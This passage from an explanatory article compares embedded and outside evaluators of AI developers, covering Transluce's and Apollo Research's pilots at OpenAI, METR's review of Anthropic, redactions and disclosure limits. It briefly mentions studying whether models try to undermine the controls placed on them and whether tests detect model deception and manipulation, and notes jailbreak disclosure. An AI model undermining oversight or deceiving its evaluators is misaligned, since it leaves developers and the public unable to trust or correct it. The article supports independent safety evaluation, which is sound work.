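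| Explaining the limits | Researcher decides | METR could disclose redactions and whether they mattered | Transluce can disclose whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Publication | Researcher decides, but may break the developer's terms | METR published its own review | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results about unreleased models |

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, which gives someone outside the company's management a chance to act on findings that the public cannot see.

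Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

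Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to explain the limits of its work essential. By early December, Apollo was warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that the investigation might not reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

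Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for what such embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. There is also no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, so readers will at least be able to compare those conditions with a published standard.

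### What insiders and outsiders miss

Some problems are visible only from inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm while the developer is still using it internally, before outsiders can test it. The danger may also depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every place it uses the model, which a researcher with an ordinary account cannot check.

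Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the true figure was more than double. METR could see the difference because it had both versions when it reviewed Anthropic.

Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a weak basis for safety standards, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but competent AI evaluators could read the same evidence differently. Publishing more of the evidence would let others test the evaluators' reasoning. Full publication is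 unrealistic because some evidence would help attackers, but that does not justify withholding information merely because it is embarrassing.

Outsiders have the advantage of numbers and variety. If Apollo's six staff work full-time for four months, they will spend about 3,800 hours on the pilot, roughly the total spent by the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge. The small team can follow a difficult problem for weeks and examine internal records, while the larger group brings many more ways of looking for flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also describes outside evaluators' diverse expertise and independence from company interests as strengths.

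Outsiders can also investigate questions that a company did not choose. Transluce's pilot concentrates on how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation, so it is unlikely to reveal that a pharmacy's AI assistant gets children's doses wrong. A pharmacist might notice the errors within a day, but only an evaluator with access to a large sample of real conversations could tell how often they happened. OpenAI has agreed to share only transcripts from training and testing, so Transluce may not be able to measure this either.

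A contract can also stop an evaluator from warning other companies. Transluce's disclosure policy makes an exception for binding agreements, although Transluce promises to follow the policy's spirit as far as those agreements allow. If its staff found a jailbreak in an unreleased OpenAI model that also worked on other developers' models, they might not be free to tell those developers. A researcher who found the same jailbreak through her own account could report it to every affected developer that day, unless she had signed a private bounty's non-disclosure agreement.
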